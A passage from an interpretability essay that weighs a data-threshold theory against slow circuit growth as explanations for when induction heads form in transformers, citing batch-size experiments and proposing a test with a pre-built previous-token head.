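The analysis compares attention patterns for the previous-token head by adding two penalties. The first is how badly a pattern fits the data, summed over all the training sequences. The second is how improbable the pattern is before the model has seen any data, which discourages large weights much as weight decay does. With more training sequences, the first penalty counts for more, while the second stays the same.

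With softmax attention, spreading attention almost evenly and attending mostly to the previous token both work better than any pattern in between. This is probably because large differences in score affect attention much more than small ones. In a sequence of 25 tokens, for example, even attention gives each token 4%. Raising one token's score by 1 increases its share to only 10%, but raising it by 3.2 increases its share to 51%.

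Because the patterns in between are worse, the best solution jumps from one to the other as the data grows. Lavie and colleagues conclude that there is "no precursor signal" before the jump, and that no one could predict it from measurements of the model. Slow escape implies the opposite. If they are right about language models, searching for hidden progress before the rise would find nothing useful, at least for the previous-token head.

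The theory describes networks that have finished training on different amounts of data, so it is unclear how its threshold corresponds to a training step within a single run. In the theory, the misfit is summed over all sequences, so more data gives it more weight relative to the penalty on large weights. In ordinary training, each update uses the average loss over a batch and the weight decay usually stays constant, so the balance between fitting the data and keeping the weights small need not shift as the model reads more text.

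The theory may therefore be better at explaining whether a head forms than when it forms. Like weight decay, it could also explain the minimum amount of repetition that induction heads seem to need. This is an inference, because the theory does not cover repetition or the second half of the circuit.

The batch-size experiments of Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a data threshold doesn't by itself determine when induction heads form. With a context length of 1,024, the heads emerged after about 51,000 sequences at a batch size of 16, but only after about 415,000 at a batch size of 512. If 51,000 sequences are enough to make the circuit the best solution, the large-batch model had seen that many after 100 updates, but its induction heads emerged only after 810. Slow growth of the circuit could account for the 710 updates in between.

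The two accounts are compatible, since the best solution could change first and the model could then take a long time to reach the new one. Researchers could separate them by training a model on a small, fixed set of sequences and giving it a finished previous-token head at the start. They would have to keep the usual weight decay and leave the head's weights free to change, unlike the clamped parts in Singh and colleagues' experiments.

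If the induction head is useful from the start and only slow to build, a model that starts with one should keep it whatever the size of the training set. If the best solution depends on the amount of data, the head should survive when the set is large enough, but its attention should become even when the set is smaller. Close to the threshold, a model that starts with the head should keep it for a long time, while an otherwise identical model that starts without it should fail to develop one. The test would work best with randomly generated tokens, as in the experiments of Lavie and colleagues, because a model that sees the same few natural texts many times could memorise them and no longer need to copy.
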